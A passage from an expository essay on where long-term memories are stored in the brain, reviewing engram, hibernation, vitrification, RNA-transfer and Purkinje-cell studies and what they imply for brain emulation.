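Some researchers agree that the memory survives but attribute the mouse's failure to recall it to the mismatch in drug state discussed earlier, rather than to missing structural changes, as the MIT group does. *Rehebbilitating Memory*, a commentary on the debate, uses the main evidence for the drug-state view to argue against the MIT explanation. If a second dose of the inhibitor can restore natural recall while the structural changes are still missing, the lack of those changes can't be what prevents recall.

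This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on labelling cells or stimulating them with light. But a familiar internal state doesn't easily explain the PAK1 result, in which changing the labelled cells restored recall without a second dose of anisomycin. Both explanations could be right if that state acts as an extra cue and helps a weakened engram reach its threshold.

### Other kinds of amnesia

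Light can also restore memories that animals forget naturally, without an inhibitor. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports this for infantile amnesia, the normal forgetting of early experiences. Mice received shocks at 17 days old, and shining light on their labelled cells at 63 days made the mice freeze. Mice that had visited the same chamber without shocks had just as many labelled cells but did not freeze.

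In mice that model early Alzheimer's disease, activating engram cells with light also brought back a fear that the animals no longer showed. *Optogenetics*, a review of the method's use in Alzheimer's research, reports that inducing LTP at the synapses onto those cells restored spine density and long-term memory. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) warns that light also changes the activity of other neurons in the region, so the recovery may not be due to the engram cells alone.

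Evidence from sleep-deprived mice does not rely on freezing. Mice normally spend more time with an unfamiliar mouse than with a cagemate, and lose this preference once they know the newcomer. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, mice that lost sleep after such a meeting later treated the other mouse as a stranger. When the researchers reactivated the labelled cells with light two days before the test, the mice showed no preference, as though they recognised the other animal. The test involved no light, so the memory had apparently become accessible to natural cues. However, the light session may have worked like new learning, and a missing preference is only indirect evidence of recognition.

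Silent engrams may be a normal stage of memory. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which cells in the prefrontal cortex formed an engram on the day of training, but natural cues could not activate it until about two weeks later. Meanwhile, the hippocampal engram gradually fell silent. It is much less certain that people have silent engrams. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* proposes them as an explanation for functional amnesia, in which people lose their past but can still form new memories, but notes that there is no compelling animal model of the condition.

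### Erased or silent after PKMζ inhibitors?

Drugs that target PKMζ raise the same question, because researchers usually describe them as "erasing" memories. The main evidence for erasure is that the amnesia outlasts the drug. *Criteria for identifying the molecular basis of the engram (CaMKII, PKMzeta)* makes this argument about early work with ZIP. In *PKMζ drives spatial memory reconsolidation but not maintenance*, rats that received ZIP in the hippocampus after recalling the location of a hidden platform were still impaired at least seven days later.

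If amnesia outlasts the drug, the drug is no longer blocking recall directly, but the memory may still exist. The anisomycin mice also stayed amnesic in the training chamber, yet they froze when light activated their engram cells. Nobody appears to have labelled engram cells, given ZIP or ζ-stat, and then tried to trigger the memory with light.

If the MIT account is right, strong light should restore the learned response in such an experiment. ζ-stat reverses LTP without weakening unstimulated synapses, so it should leave engram cells in much the same condition as anisomycin does, with their connections in place but no longer strengthened. If light failed to restore the response, and the cells still fired normally and carried enough of the light-sensitive channel, that would be much better evidence that continuing kinase activity holds part of the memory itself.

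## What survives when brain activity stops and synapses disappear?

The mice's brains kept working throughout the light experiments, except perhaps for a few hours under the drug. Hibernation and some kinds of surgery are much more drastic interruptions, since such surgery can stop nearly all of the brain's electrical activity and hibernation can remove many of its synapses.

### Cooling a brain until it falls silent

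Surgeons repairing the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, sometimes have to stop a patient's blood flow completely. To protect the brain, they first cool the patient, often to about 18 °C. Many teams wait until an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, goes flat. They then stop the circulation, typically for 20 to 40 minutes. This procedure is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. Patients who recover from it without complications still know who they are and remember their earlier lives.

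If long-term memories consisted of signals circulating continuously among neurons, these patients would have lost them. The memories must therefore lie in something that lasts without ongoing activity. This makes emulation simpler in one respect, because the model could start from rest, as the patients do, without a record of which neurons were firing during the scan.

The clinical evidence is not very precise. A scalp EEG can't detect a few scattered neurons firing. Follow-up studies mostly test attention and learning new material, such as word lists, so the evidence that old memories survive comes mainly from everyday experience with patients. Doctors and families would notice if someone had forgotten their whole life, but they could easily miss the loss of scattered memories. Some patients also do worse afterwards. Reich, Uysal and colleagues (1999), in *Neuropsychologic outcome after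 deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults*, linked arrests of 25 minutes or longer to problems with memory and fine movement. Lack of oxygen is a more likely cause than the pause in brain activity.

Circulatory arrest also provides little evidence about whether memory depends on specific molecules, because cooling slows chemical reactions. If reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling, going from 37 °C to 18 °C slows them by a factor of 2^1.9, or about 3.7. Half an hour of arrest is then equivalent to about eight minutes of reactions at body temperature. The patient's synapses and nearly all their proteins would still be in place, and either could hold the memory.

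Vitrification stops chemistry almost entirely by cooling tissue so fast, in a solution of antifreeze chemicals, that the water hardens into a glass instead of forming ice. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) tested whether a memory survives this process in *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. They exposed newly hatched worms to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, at an age when an odour can permanently change how a worm responds to it. They vitrified the worms at the next larval stage and then revived them. As adults, the worms still showed the learned response to the smell.

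No other laboratory appears to have replicated this result. It also concerns one simple response, in an animal whose wiring varies little between individuals. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2025) reports that mouse hippocampal tissue recovered near-normal signalling after vitrification and could still undergo LTP. This shows that the tissue could still strengthen its synapses, but not that it had kept the effects of earlier learning. And since vitrification preserves molecules along with connections, even if a trained mouse's memory survived the process intact, we wouldn't know which of the two had held it.

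### Spines that come and go

Experiments in which the synapses themselves disappear are more informative. Some of this happens all the time. Spines in the mouse hippocampus last one to two weeks on average, according to a 2015 study from Mark Schnitzer's laboratory at Stanford University. If the average is ten days and every spine is equally likely to vanish on any given day, the fraction left after *t* days is

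fraction left = e^(−*t*/10)

About 90% of the spines would remain after one day, but only 5% after 30 days.

A memory may not need the hippocampus for much longer than that. Stanford's *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store* explains that mice lose a memory if surgery disrupts the hippocampus within about a month of learning, but keep it if the surgery comes later. By then the neocortex holds the memory, and many spines there last much longer. Connections are also normally replaced gradually, so while most are still in place, they could guide the formation of new ones, much as Crick's proteins are replaced one at a time and pass their state on to their replacements.

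Hibernation removes connections much faster. *Effects of natural deep hypothermia on cognitive abilities in mammals*, a review, reports that hibernating animals have very little electrical activity in the brain, and smaller neurons and fewer spines in the hippocampus. Yet European ground squirrels recognised familiar individuals after a winter of hibernation. In *Memory on ice*, Columbian ground squirrels that had learned a maze went back into it after nine months of hibernation. They did better from the first trial than squirrels new to the maze, which needed at least five trials to catch up.

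Such studies rarely measure memory and synapses in the same animals. They also can't easily compare a squirrel that hibernated with an otherwise identical one that didn't.

### Two days of artificial hibernation

In 2020, Takeshi Sakurai's group at the University of Tsukuba put mice into a state resembling hibernation by activating certain neurons in the brain. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues used this method to keep mice in that state for two days. Beforehand, some mice had learned to fear one chamber but not another, and some had learned where to find sugar pellets in a maze.

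Firing in the hippocampus fell by about 70%. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that the brain began losing synapses within 30 minutes, and that more than half of those in the hippocampus were gone within 24 hours. A mouse normally loses about a tenth of its spines in a day and grows a similar number. Large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones. This is surprising because large spines usually belong to strong synapses, and many neuroscientists had expected strong synapses to preserve memories.

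After waking, the mice remembered both the chamber and the maze as well as mice that had not hibernated. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), a statement from Sakurai's institute, adds that recall improved in some cases. The hippocampus still represented the animals' surroundings as it had before hibernation, which the team assessed using place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

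The team could test memory only after the mice woke from hibernation. By the time the mice had recovered, many of the lost spines had reappeared at the same places on the dendrites. The experiment therefore shows that a memory can survive the temporary loss of half the synapses in the hippocampus, but not that a mouse can remember anything while those synapses are missing.

The number of synapses an animal loses is a poor guide to how much it will forget, and losing fewer can do more harm. *Perineuronal nets affect memory and learning after synapse withdrawal* describes animals cooled to 16–18 °C for 45 minutes. They lost only about 20% of the synapses counted in hippocampal region CA1 and a day later had more than before cooling, but their memory for places got worse. Natural torpor, the short spells of low metabolism that mice enter, may not remove synapses. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength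 and restores memory performance in a mouse model* found no synapse loss after one bout, and stronger fear memory. Artificial hibernation is thus an unusual state for a mouse.

### The synapses that remained

To find out which synapses had survived, Lin's team attached fluorescent markers to the synapses between engram cells. They located the markers with a light microscope, then examined the same spots in much finer detail with an electron microscope. Many of the marked synapses sat close together on the same dendrite but received input from different axons, the neurons' output fibres. Hibernation reduced the number of marked synapses but tended to spare these clusters.

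It also tended to spare spines connected to multi-synaptic boutons, sending terminals that each contact several spines. Random loss would have had the opposite effect. If each spine independently had a 45% chance of surviving, a terminal that contacted two spines would keep both only 20% of the time. Something probably protects these groups of spines, though the brain could also have formed new groups.

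Recall could depend on how synapses are clustered as well as on their strengths. Dendrites can respond much more strongly to several inputs that arrive close together than to the same inputs spread across the cell. An emulation that only added up a neuron's inputs would not reproduce this difference, even if it had every connection and strength right.

For comparison, the team kept other mice under prolonged anaesthesia and also gave them a drug. These mice lost many synapses too, but their clusters were disrupted and the memory was gone. Live Science describes the drug as a molecule that stops neurons from strengthening their synapses. It appears in the study's data files as CytoD, presumably cytochalasin D, which disrupts the protein filaments that give a spine its shape. Such a drug could prevent lost spines from growing back. The mice might have forgotten for that reason, which weakens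 the evidence that the clusters hold the memory.

The team also tested anaesthetised mice without the drug. Since the main comparison relies on mice that received the drug, anaesthesia alone may not have been enough to cause amnesia. Either way, the two groups differed in more than cluster survival.

### A map of engram cells

A study of ordinary learning had already drawn attention to multi-synaptic boutons. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used *c-fos* to label neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. The label was an enzyme whose stain is visible under an electron microscope. A week later, they reconstructed the connections from CA3 to CA1 in three of these mice and in two mice that had visited the chamber without a shock. Each block of tissue contained about 200,000 synapses.

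The labelled CA3 axons had about 1.6 times as many multi-synaptic boutons as unlabelled ones and correspondingly fewer ordinary terminals, so each terminal contacted about 19% more spines on average. The labelled neurons had no more spines or terminals than their neighbours. Mice that had not received a shock showed none of the changes in boutons and contacts, so merely being active in a new place does not seem to produce them.

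| In the three shocked mice | Unlabelled CA3 axons | Labelled CA3 axons |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-synaptic boutons contacting more than two spines | 11% | 26% |
| Most spines on one bouton | 4 | 6 |
| Median volume of contacted spine heads | 0.024 µm³ | 0.031–0.032 µm³ |
| Median volume of terminals | 0.11–0.13 µm³ | 0.19–0.21 µm³ |
| Measured spines that belonged to labelled CA1 cells | 191 of 1,303 (14.7%) | 216 of 1,427 (15.1%) |

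In the last row, labelled CA3 cells contacted labelled CA1 cells hardly more often than unlabelled CA3 cells did. This was surprising because neurons that are active together during learning are usually thought to strengthen their connections with one another, which should make contacts between labelled cells unusually common. Similarly, synapses had bigger spines if the incoming axon was labelled, whether or not the receiving cell was.

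The counts don't rule out a modest preference. Even if the spines are treated as independent, the difference between 15.1% and 14.7% has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because the spines came from only three mice. The *c-fos* label also misses neurons whose activity was too weak to switch the gene on.

Other results do show a preference. Uytiepo and colleagues cite an earlier light-microscopy study that examined cells sooner after learning and found that co-active CA3 and CA1 cells preferentially connected with each other. They suggest that this preference may come first and fade within a week. The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* reports that Bong-Kiun Kaang's group found more and larger synapses between engram cells after learning. The preferential connections that Tonegawa's group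 measured in amnesic mice ran from the dentate gyrus to CA3, a different part of the circuit.

Lin's clusters are compatible with the map. Uytiepo and colleagues counted how often labelled cells connect, whereas Lin and colleagues looked at where on the dendrite those connections sit. Connections between engram cells could be no more common than chance and still form clusters. Both studies give reason to examine multi-synaptic boutons, but they aren't fully independent. OIST's *Kazumasa Z. Tanaka*, a profile of the hibernation study's leader, lists Uytiepo and two other members of the mapping team as co-authors of that study.

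### What carried the memory through hibernation?

The Tsukuba institute overstated the evidence when it said that retention depends on the spatial arrangement of engram synapses and not on the strength of individual ones. Lin told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that the team had found a correlation between clusters and memory retention but had "not yet proven a causal link". To prove one, researchers would have to break up the clusters while leaving other synapses alone, or protect the clusters under a treatment that normally causes forgetting. Tanaka told Live Science that the findings are not evidence against a role for LTP in forming memories.

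Redundancy might explain the result without any special role for clusters. Suppose a neuron receives 20 inputs from other engram cells and fires if any six of them are active. If each input has a 45% chance of surviving, nine will survive on average, and about 94% of such neurons will still have at least six. A memory spread over enough synapses could withstand the random loss of half of them. The anaesthetised mice lost many synapses and forgot, which would be good evidence against this explanation if the drug weren't a confound.

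The memory may also have depended on spines growing back where they had been, in which case something must have preserved their locations. This could be as simple as the axon and its terminal staying in place when a spine withdraws, since a new spine at that spot would have few other partners available. The surviving clusters might also guide regrowth, or a protein left in the dendrite might mark the place.

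Perineuronal nets are a less likely guide. Most excitatory cells in the hippocampus lack them, and removing them in the cooling study did not worsen the memory loss.

However, a new spine in the same place as an old one may have connected to a different axon. Uytiepo and colleagues measured a median distance of about 0.25 micrometres between neighbouring spines in CA1. Researchers have to use light microscopes to watch spines disappear and return in a living brain, and these microscopes can't reliably separate points so close together.

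Finally, other brain regions may have helped the hippocampus. Lin's team included mice with hippocampal lesions in their tests of the two chambers. This check matters because if mice can tell the chambers apart without a hippocampus, we learn little about how they remember from the loss of half its synapses. The Stanford account suggests that a memory less than a month old would still need the hippocampus. But even if recall needs the hippocampus, part of the memory could be stored elsewhere, and the neocortex could have helped retrain the hippocampus as its synapses returned.

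Hibernation also changes the neocortex. *Pronounced Neuroplasticity in the Primary Visual Cortex of the 13-Lined Ground Squirrel* reports that neurons in visual and touch areas had shorter dendrites during torpor. Nobody has shown that the same happens in the regions that would hold a mouse's memory of a chamber.

### One snapshot of a brain

Brain emulation would probably start from a single structural map of a preserved brain. At the moment of preservation, the animal could have recalled its memories using only what its brain contained then, so for recall the map needs to capture that state. Many of the mapped spines would have disappeared within weeks had the animal lived, but the map doesn't have to predict which synapses would have lasted.

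A map made in the middle of hibernation would contain less than half of the usual hippocampal synapses. An emulation built directly from it might fail to recall the shock chamber, even though the mouse would have remembered it after waking. The emulation might first have to regrow the missing spines, which would require a rule for regrowth and a record of whatever marks their locations. An electron microscope could show the marker if it is an axon terminal, but if it is a protein, the map would have to include that protein, at least as a label for where a spine should go.

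If synapses withdraw before preservation is complete, the same problem could arise on a smaller scale in any brain preserved after a period without oxygen, though a map of an awake, healthy brain avoids it.

The mapping study is discouraging for decoding. Uytiepo and colleagues knew which cells had been active during learning only because they had labelled them beforehand. Without that label, an observer could not have found the engram by looking for CA3 and CA1 cells that were unusually well connected to one another. The observer might infer from complex multi-synaptic boutons that an axon had taken part in some emotional learning, but not what the animal had learned. An emulation would instead have to copy the boutons, the positions of synapses along each dendrite and the strengths of those synapses.

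## Are some memories stored in molecules inside the cell?

Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain stores memories mainly in molecules inside neurons. If it did, a model of synapses alone would miss them. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of connections and their strengths rather than molecular details. But the minority view has serious defenders, and some striking experiments support it.

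The usual candidates are RNA and epigenetic marks. Besides messenger RNA, cells make many kinds of RNA that they never translate into protein, and some of these regulate genes. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags that make a gene more or less active without altering its sequence. Some attach to the DNA, like the methyl groups that inspired Crick's scheme, and others attach to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around.

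### Why synapses might be a poor store

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that much of what animals remember consists of facts, such as how much time passes between two events. To calculate with a duration, the brain has to store it as a quantity it can retrieve. A synapse's strength depends on the timing of past activity but also on other things, such as how often the activity occurred, so the brain can't recover the duration from the strength alone.

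Gershman (2022) supports this argument in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* with an experiment by Cole and colleagues. Animals learned that an outcome came five seconds after a first cue ended. The researchers then presented the first cue followed by a second one. The animals later responded more strongly to the second cue, even though only the first had been paired with the outcome. If learning only links events more or less strongly, the second cue's indirect link to the outcome should have been weaker. The result makes sense if the animals remembered the five-second gap and inferred that the second cue fell closer to the outcome.

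This is good evidence that animals remember durations, but it gives little indication of where they store them. A network can represent elapsed time through a changing pattern of activity, and its synapses could store which pattern to produce. Gershman discusses such models and objects that none fully explains how animals store times and places and then use them flexibly. The objection is fair, but nobody has a full molecular explanation either.

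Another objection concerns the timing of learning. Synapses normally change when two neurons fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other, yet animals learn to avoid a taste when sickness follows 12 hours later. Something must bridge that gap while the memory forms, but it need not be what stores the memory for the following year.

The durability of memories is a better argument for storage inside the cell. Gershman accepts that theories of synaptic storage can probably cope with the ordinary turnover of spines, and puts more weight on cases where the brain changes drastically. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis takes apart synapses that they needed for learning about smells. Flatworms reportedly remember their training after losing their heads and growing new ones, though this is controversial. Like the result from hibernating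 mice, the fly result shows that a memory can outlast many synapses, but it doesn't identify what preserved the memory.

Molecular storage would also use little energy. Adding one unit to a strand of RNA takes about one molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, and can record two bits. By Gershman's figures, changing a synapse takes about 10,000 times as much energy and records four or five bits, so RNA would use several thousand times less energy per bit. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) cites a far larger advantage, 13 orders of magnitude, but that figure compares computing with molecules to computing with spikes. A neuron must still send a remembered fact as spikes before an animal can act on it, so molecular storage would save only part of the energy that spikes use.

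Thirty places on the DNA, each with or without a methyl group, can store 30 bits, or about as much as seven synapses. The molecular biologist Robin Holliday pointed out that they allow 2³⁰ patterns, or more than a billion, but they hold only one pattern at a time. A genome has millions of such places, but to use them all as a memory, a neuron would have to set and read them separately, and Gershman concedes that the code is unknown.

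In Gershman's theory, molecules inside neurons store a model of how the world works, while synapses store learned shortcuts for interpreting what the senses detect. Losing synapses could therefore make a stored fact hard to recall without erasing it. Gershman calls the theory "just a sketch".

The idea's weakest point is how a neuron would read the stored fact. Epigenetic marks change how much a neuron uses particular genes, but making a protein from a gene takes minutes, and a person can recall a name in a second. The marks can therefore affect quick recall only through molecules the cell has already made, such as channels and receptors. A neuron might read RNA faster, but nobody has found a mechanism that turns a number stored in RNA into a pattern of spikes.

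Gershman also fairly criticizes the evidence for synapses. Many experiments show that an animal needs a synaptic change to express a memory, but they don't prove that the synapse stores it. Experiments on molecules have to meet the same standard.

### Sensitisation that returns

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon, a small spout, when something touches it. After a series of shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon in for much longer, and this sensitisation can last for days. Part of the change occurs at synapses between sensory and motor neurons. Researchers can grow these neurons in pairs in a dish and use pulses of serotonin in place of shocks.

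Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, counted the swellings through which each sensory neuron contacted its motor neuron. Five pulses of serotonin nearly doubled the number of swellings within a day. When the team then gave a reminder pulse followed by anisomycin, the number fell to 124% of its starting level, not significantly different from the 109% in untrained pairs. Anisomycin without the reminder left it at 192%.

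After the reminder and the drug, the neurons lost 56% of their original contacts as well as 68% of those grown since training, and they also grew others. Even trained pairs whose total stayed high lost about half of their new contacts and a third of their original ones in a day. The neurons seem to regulate how many contacts they have without preserving particular ones, so something other than the individual contacts must set the total.

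The team then tried a similar procedure on whole slugs. Two days after five bouts of shocks, the slugs kept their siphons in for an average of 54 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for untrained slugs. A reminder and anisomycin brought this down to 5 seconds. Three more bouts of shocks raised it back to 57 seconds, although three bouts had no lasting effect on slugs without earlier training. The groups had 11 and 12 slugs. Sensitisation also returned after chelerythrine, a kinase inhibitor, had suppressed it. This work is why Glanzman doubts that drugs that target PKMζ erase memories.

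Some trace of the training clearly survived. Chen and colleagues suggest that it could be the whole memory, perhaps stored in the nucleus, or only a "primer" that makes the memory easier to rebuild. It could also be a surviving change at synapses, because the team counted contacts in a dish but measured memory in whole animals, whose reflex involves other neurons too. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* describes dish experiments from different laboratories in which the same kind of treatment returned synapses to their original strength, so strength recovered along with structure. But nobody checked every relevant synapse in the slugs that relearned.

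Chen and colleagues also found that a drug that preserves certain marks on histones stopped chelerythrine from suppressing sensitisation. This suggests that histone marks are involved in expressing the memory. There is reason to doubt that they store it, though, because the trace survived chelerythrine, which apparently removes those marks, so the team considered DNA methylation a better candidate. Pearce, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation in the consolidation and maintenance*, later found that blocking the DNA-methylating enzyme around the time of training prevented the memory from forming and from being rebuilt later. Blocking the enzyme later eliminated even an established memory.

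Evidence from gene activity makes a simple version of nuclear storage less likely. *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization* reports that most changes in gene activity caused by learning in *Aplysia* fade before the animal has completely forgotten. It also cites earlier evidence that a reminder can revive a seemingly forgotten memory without notable changes in gene activity. If DNA marks hold the memory, most of them must do so without keeping the affected genes unusually active or quiet.

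Storing memories in the nucleus also raises Lisman's old worry about how the nucleus could control each synapse separately. Chen and colleagues ask how the nucleus could direct a replacement synapse to the right partner. Sensitisation avoids this problem because strengthening many of a sensory neuron's synapses together would be enough to produce it. A memory that depends on particular synapses would need something outside the nucleus to identify them.

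### Transferring sensitisation with RNA

If RNA stores a memory, transferring the RNA to another animal might transfer the memory too. In 1962, James McConnell reported that flatworms acquired a learned fear by eating trained flatworms. Hundreds of experiments on rodents followed, and by one count about half found some transfer. Most neuroscientists gave up on the idea because the results were unreliable. Gershman thinks they were too hasty, partly because the experiments used different extracts and methods.

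Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) revived the question in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*. They shocked slugs on two consecutive days, extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into untrained slugs. A day later, the seven slugs given this RNA kept their siphons withdrawn for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for seven slugs given RNA from untrained donors. A drug that blocks DNA methylation prevented the effect. The response lasted 1.4 seconds in seven slugs given the drug with the RNA, compared with 36 seconds in only three slugs given the RNA without the drug.

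RNA from trained donors also made sensory neurons in a dish fire about 57% more spikes in response to the same current, but it had no such effect on motor neurons. Sensitisation normally produces the same pattern. The average strength of synapses did not change significantly, though 5 of 32 strengthened by more than 150%.

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this study the strongest challenge yet to synaptic storage. But sensitisation is a general increase in a reflex and does not associate one event with another. The animals already had the circuit for withdrawing the siphon, so the RNA only had to make the right kind of neuron more excitable, much as a hormone might.

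The controls also don't rule out the possibility that RNA from shocked slugs carries a general signal of stress or injury. Occasional batches of slugs failed to become sensitised despite the shocks, but Bédécarrats and colleagues excluded them and did not extract their RNA. Testing that RNA could have helped to show whether the effect came from the memory or from being shocked.

A stronger experiment would transfer a learned association. Gershman describes a 1966 flatworm study by Jacobson and colleagues, in which RNA from worms trained with paired lights and shocks made untrained worms respond to light. RNA from worms given the same lights and shocks unpaired did not. That is the right kind of control, but such an old result in a disputed field needs a modern replication.

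More recent evidence comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. According to Gershman, worms learn to avoid a toxic bacterium, and a small RNA called P11, packed in virus-like particles, can pass this avoidance to other worms. So RNA can carry a specific learned response. But this system links one RNA to one natural danger, and nothing suggests that it could record an arbitrary fact, such as the layout of a maze.

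### A neuron that learns an interval

The best evidence for a specific memory inside a cell comes from the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. If a puff of air to the eye repeatedly follows a tone after a fixed delay, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's large output neurons, normally hold back the blink by firing steadily. After training, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells briefly stop firing at the right moment, which lets the blink happen.

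In the standard explanation, different inputs to a Purkinje cell are active at different times after the tone, and the cell learns the interval by weakening the synapses that are active just before the puff. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014) removed this source of timing in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*. Instead of playing a tone to the ferrets, they directly stimulated the parallel fibres, which carry the tone signal to the Purkinje cell. They stimulated the same fibres every 10 milliseconds for 200 to 800 milliseconds, then stimulated the climbing fibre, which signals the puff.

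The cells learned to pause at the right time, even though the input was the same throughout and no particular fibre could signal when to pause. Weakening all the stimulated synapses would not explain this, because it would have reduced the cell's firing from the start. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that the pause was deepest 75 milliseconds before the expected climbing-fibre signal, whatever the interval. The cells still paused at the right time when the team blocked nearby inhibitory neurons. According to Gershman, later work showed that one Purkinje cell can learn more than one interval.

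This is much closer than sensitisation to Gallistel's idea of a stored fact, because the cell has recorded a duration. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* claims that no other learning observed in single cells matches the quantitative features of learned behaviour so well.

Nobody knows what records the interval. Blocking mGluR7, a glutamate receptor, disrupts the timed response, so the mechanism may involve a chain of reactions that this receptor starts. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model in which the chemistry of individual synapses holds the record. If the model is right, the memory is molecular but still synaptic. Whether or not it is right, a list of connections and their average strengths would miss the memory.

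Timing in an intact brain may also rely on the network. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*, a 2026 review, still lists timing by varied inputs alongside learned pauses in Purkinje cells. The ferret experiment shows that a Purkinje cell can learn an interval without a timed input, but it doesn't show that the cell normally does so alone. There is also no evidence that neurons in the hippocampus or neocortex store complex memories in this way.

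### Editing one gene in engram cells

Epigenetic marks also change in engram cells. *Epigenetic Changes and Chromatin Reorganization in Brain Function* reports that engram cells from the mouse hippocampus changed how they packed and used their DNA, both 90 minutes and five days after fear training. Gershman cites an example in which fear training added methyl groups to a gene in the rodent frontal cortex, and the groups were still there 30 days later. Blocking the methylating enzyme at that point weakened the memory. But drugs that block this enzyme affect many genes at once, so it is hard to know which marks matter.

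In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) changed the marks at a single gene, *Arc*, which helps regulate synaptic plasticity. They used a modified form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that binds to DNA without cutting it. The tool made *Arc* less or more active, depending on what they attached to it. As in the light experiments, they used *c-fos* to restrict the tool to cells in the dentate gyrus that had been active during learning.

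Turning *Arc* down made nine mice freeze less than nine controls in the shock chamber two days later. Turning it up after weak training made 11 mice freeze more than nine controls. The team could also reverse the increase by making the same cells produce a protein that detaches the tool from the DNA.

The edits still worked when the team switched them on four days after training, once the memory had consolidated. Three days later, mice with more active *Arc* froze more than controls, and mice with less active *Arc* froze less. The researchers used one-tailed tests for some of the main comparisons, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the expected direction. They also note that they studied only one gene, one brain region and one task, all in male mice.

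This is strong evidence that epigenetic marks can control how readily a mouse expresses a memory, but weak evidence that they contain the memory. In mice that visited the chamber without a shock, the tool raised *Arc* activity but not freezing, so the fear had to come from what the mice had learned. If the team had labelled the cells for a different memory, making *Arc* more active would presumably have strengthened the expression of that one instead. What the animal remembers depends on which cells receive the edit and how they connect. Since *Arc* affects synapses, the edit may well act by changing their strength.

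### Astrocytes

Part of the engram could also lie outside neurons, in astrocytes, cells that surround many synapses and help clear away neurotransmitter. The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) reports that researchers are arguing that astrocytes belong in the memory trace, but that a lack of tools has hindered attempts to prove they take part in recall.

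Even if astrocytes are necessary for recall, they may not store anything. If an astrocyte cleared glutamate more slowly after learning, nearby synapses would have a stronger effect, and a model could represent this by making those synapses stronger. An emulation would need to represent the astrocyte separately if learning had changed how it responded to a cue and the neurons' own properties did not capture that change.

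### When would molecular detail be unavoidable?

Suppose two neurons have the same connections and synaptic strengths, and respond alike to brief electrical tests, such as a single incoming spike or a short pulse of current. If they still respond differently to a memory cue because learning left their molecules in different states, the usual effective parameters leave out part of the memory. An emulation would need some information about those molecules to recall it correctly.

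| Comparison | Same connections and electrical behaviour? | Different recall? | What the difference records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slugs with suppressed sensitisation and untrained slugs (Chen and colleagues) | Similar number of contacts, but only in a dish | No, they differ only after more shocks | Earlier shocks |
| Slugs given RNA from trained or untrained donors (Bédécarrats and colleagues) | No, sensory neurons in a dish differ in excitability | Yes | A stronger reflex |
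| Purkinje cells trained on different intervals (Johansson and colleagues) | Possibly, but not matched cell by cell | Yes | A specific duration |
| Mice with *Arc* turned up or down (Coda and colleagues) | Unknown | Yes | How strongly to express a fear |

None of these results fully meets the test. A model could represent the extra excitability in the RNA experiment directly, without including any RNA. As with Chen's slugs, two animals that behave alike now can react differently to further training, so an emulation might recall correctly but learn incorrectly.

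The Purkinje cells come closest to being a case of memory stored in molecules inside the cell. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train cells on two intervals and check that their synaptic strengths and responses to brief tests matched, then change the suspected molecule and see whether the timing of the pause changed.

Even a positive result would not mean that an emulation had to simulate the chemistry. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* reproduces the learned pause without specifying which molecules cause it. An emulation could similarly give each cell an extra parameter for every interval it had learned. Finding those values in a preserved brain would be harder, because nobody can stimulate the cell and time its pause. Researchers would need to know which molecules record the interval and how to read them.

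## Can a stored pattern be recalled without simulating the machinery that wrote it?

If numbers can stand in for chemistry throughout the brain, as they might in a Purkinje cell, an emulation could recall memories without simulating any proteins. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. At any moment, a long-term memory is part of the brain's physical state.
2. That state affects recall only through a limited set of effective parameters, such as the strength of each synapse and how easily each neuron fires.
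3. Researchers can obtain the values of those parameters.
4. The values barely change during a single act of recall.
5. Therefore, a model with the right connections and values will respond to a cue as the brain would have done, without simulating the molecules that set the values.

The argument also assumes that the model's equations correctly describe how neurons respond to their inputs. With this assumption, the conclusion follows, but only for recall, because a model with permanently fixed parameters could not learn.

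### Recall in a network of eleven units

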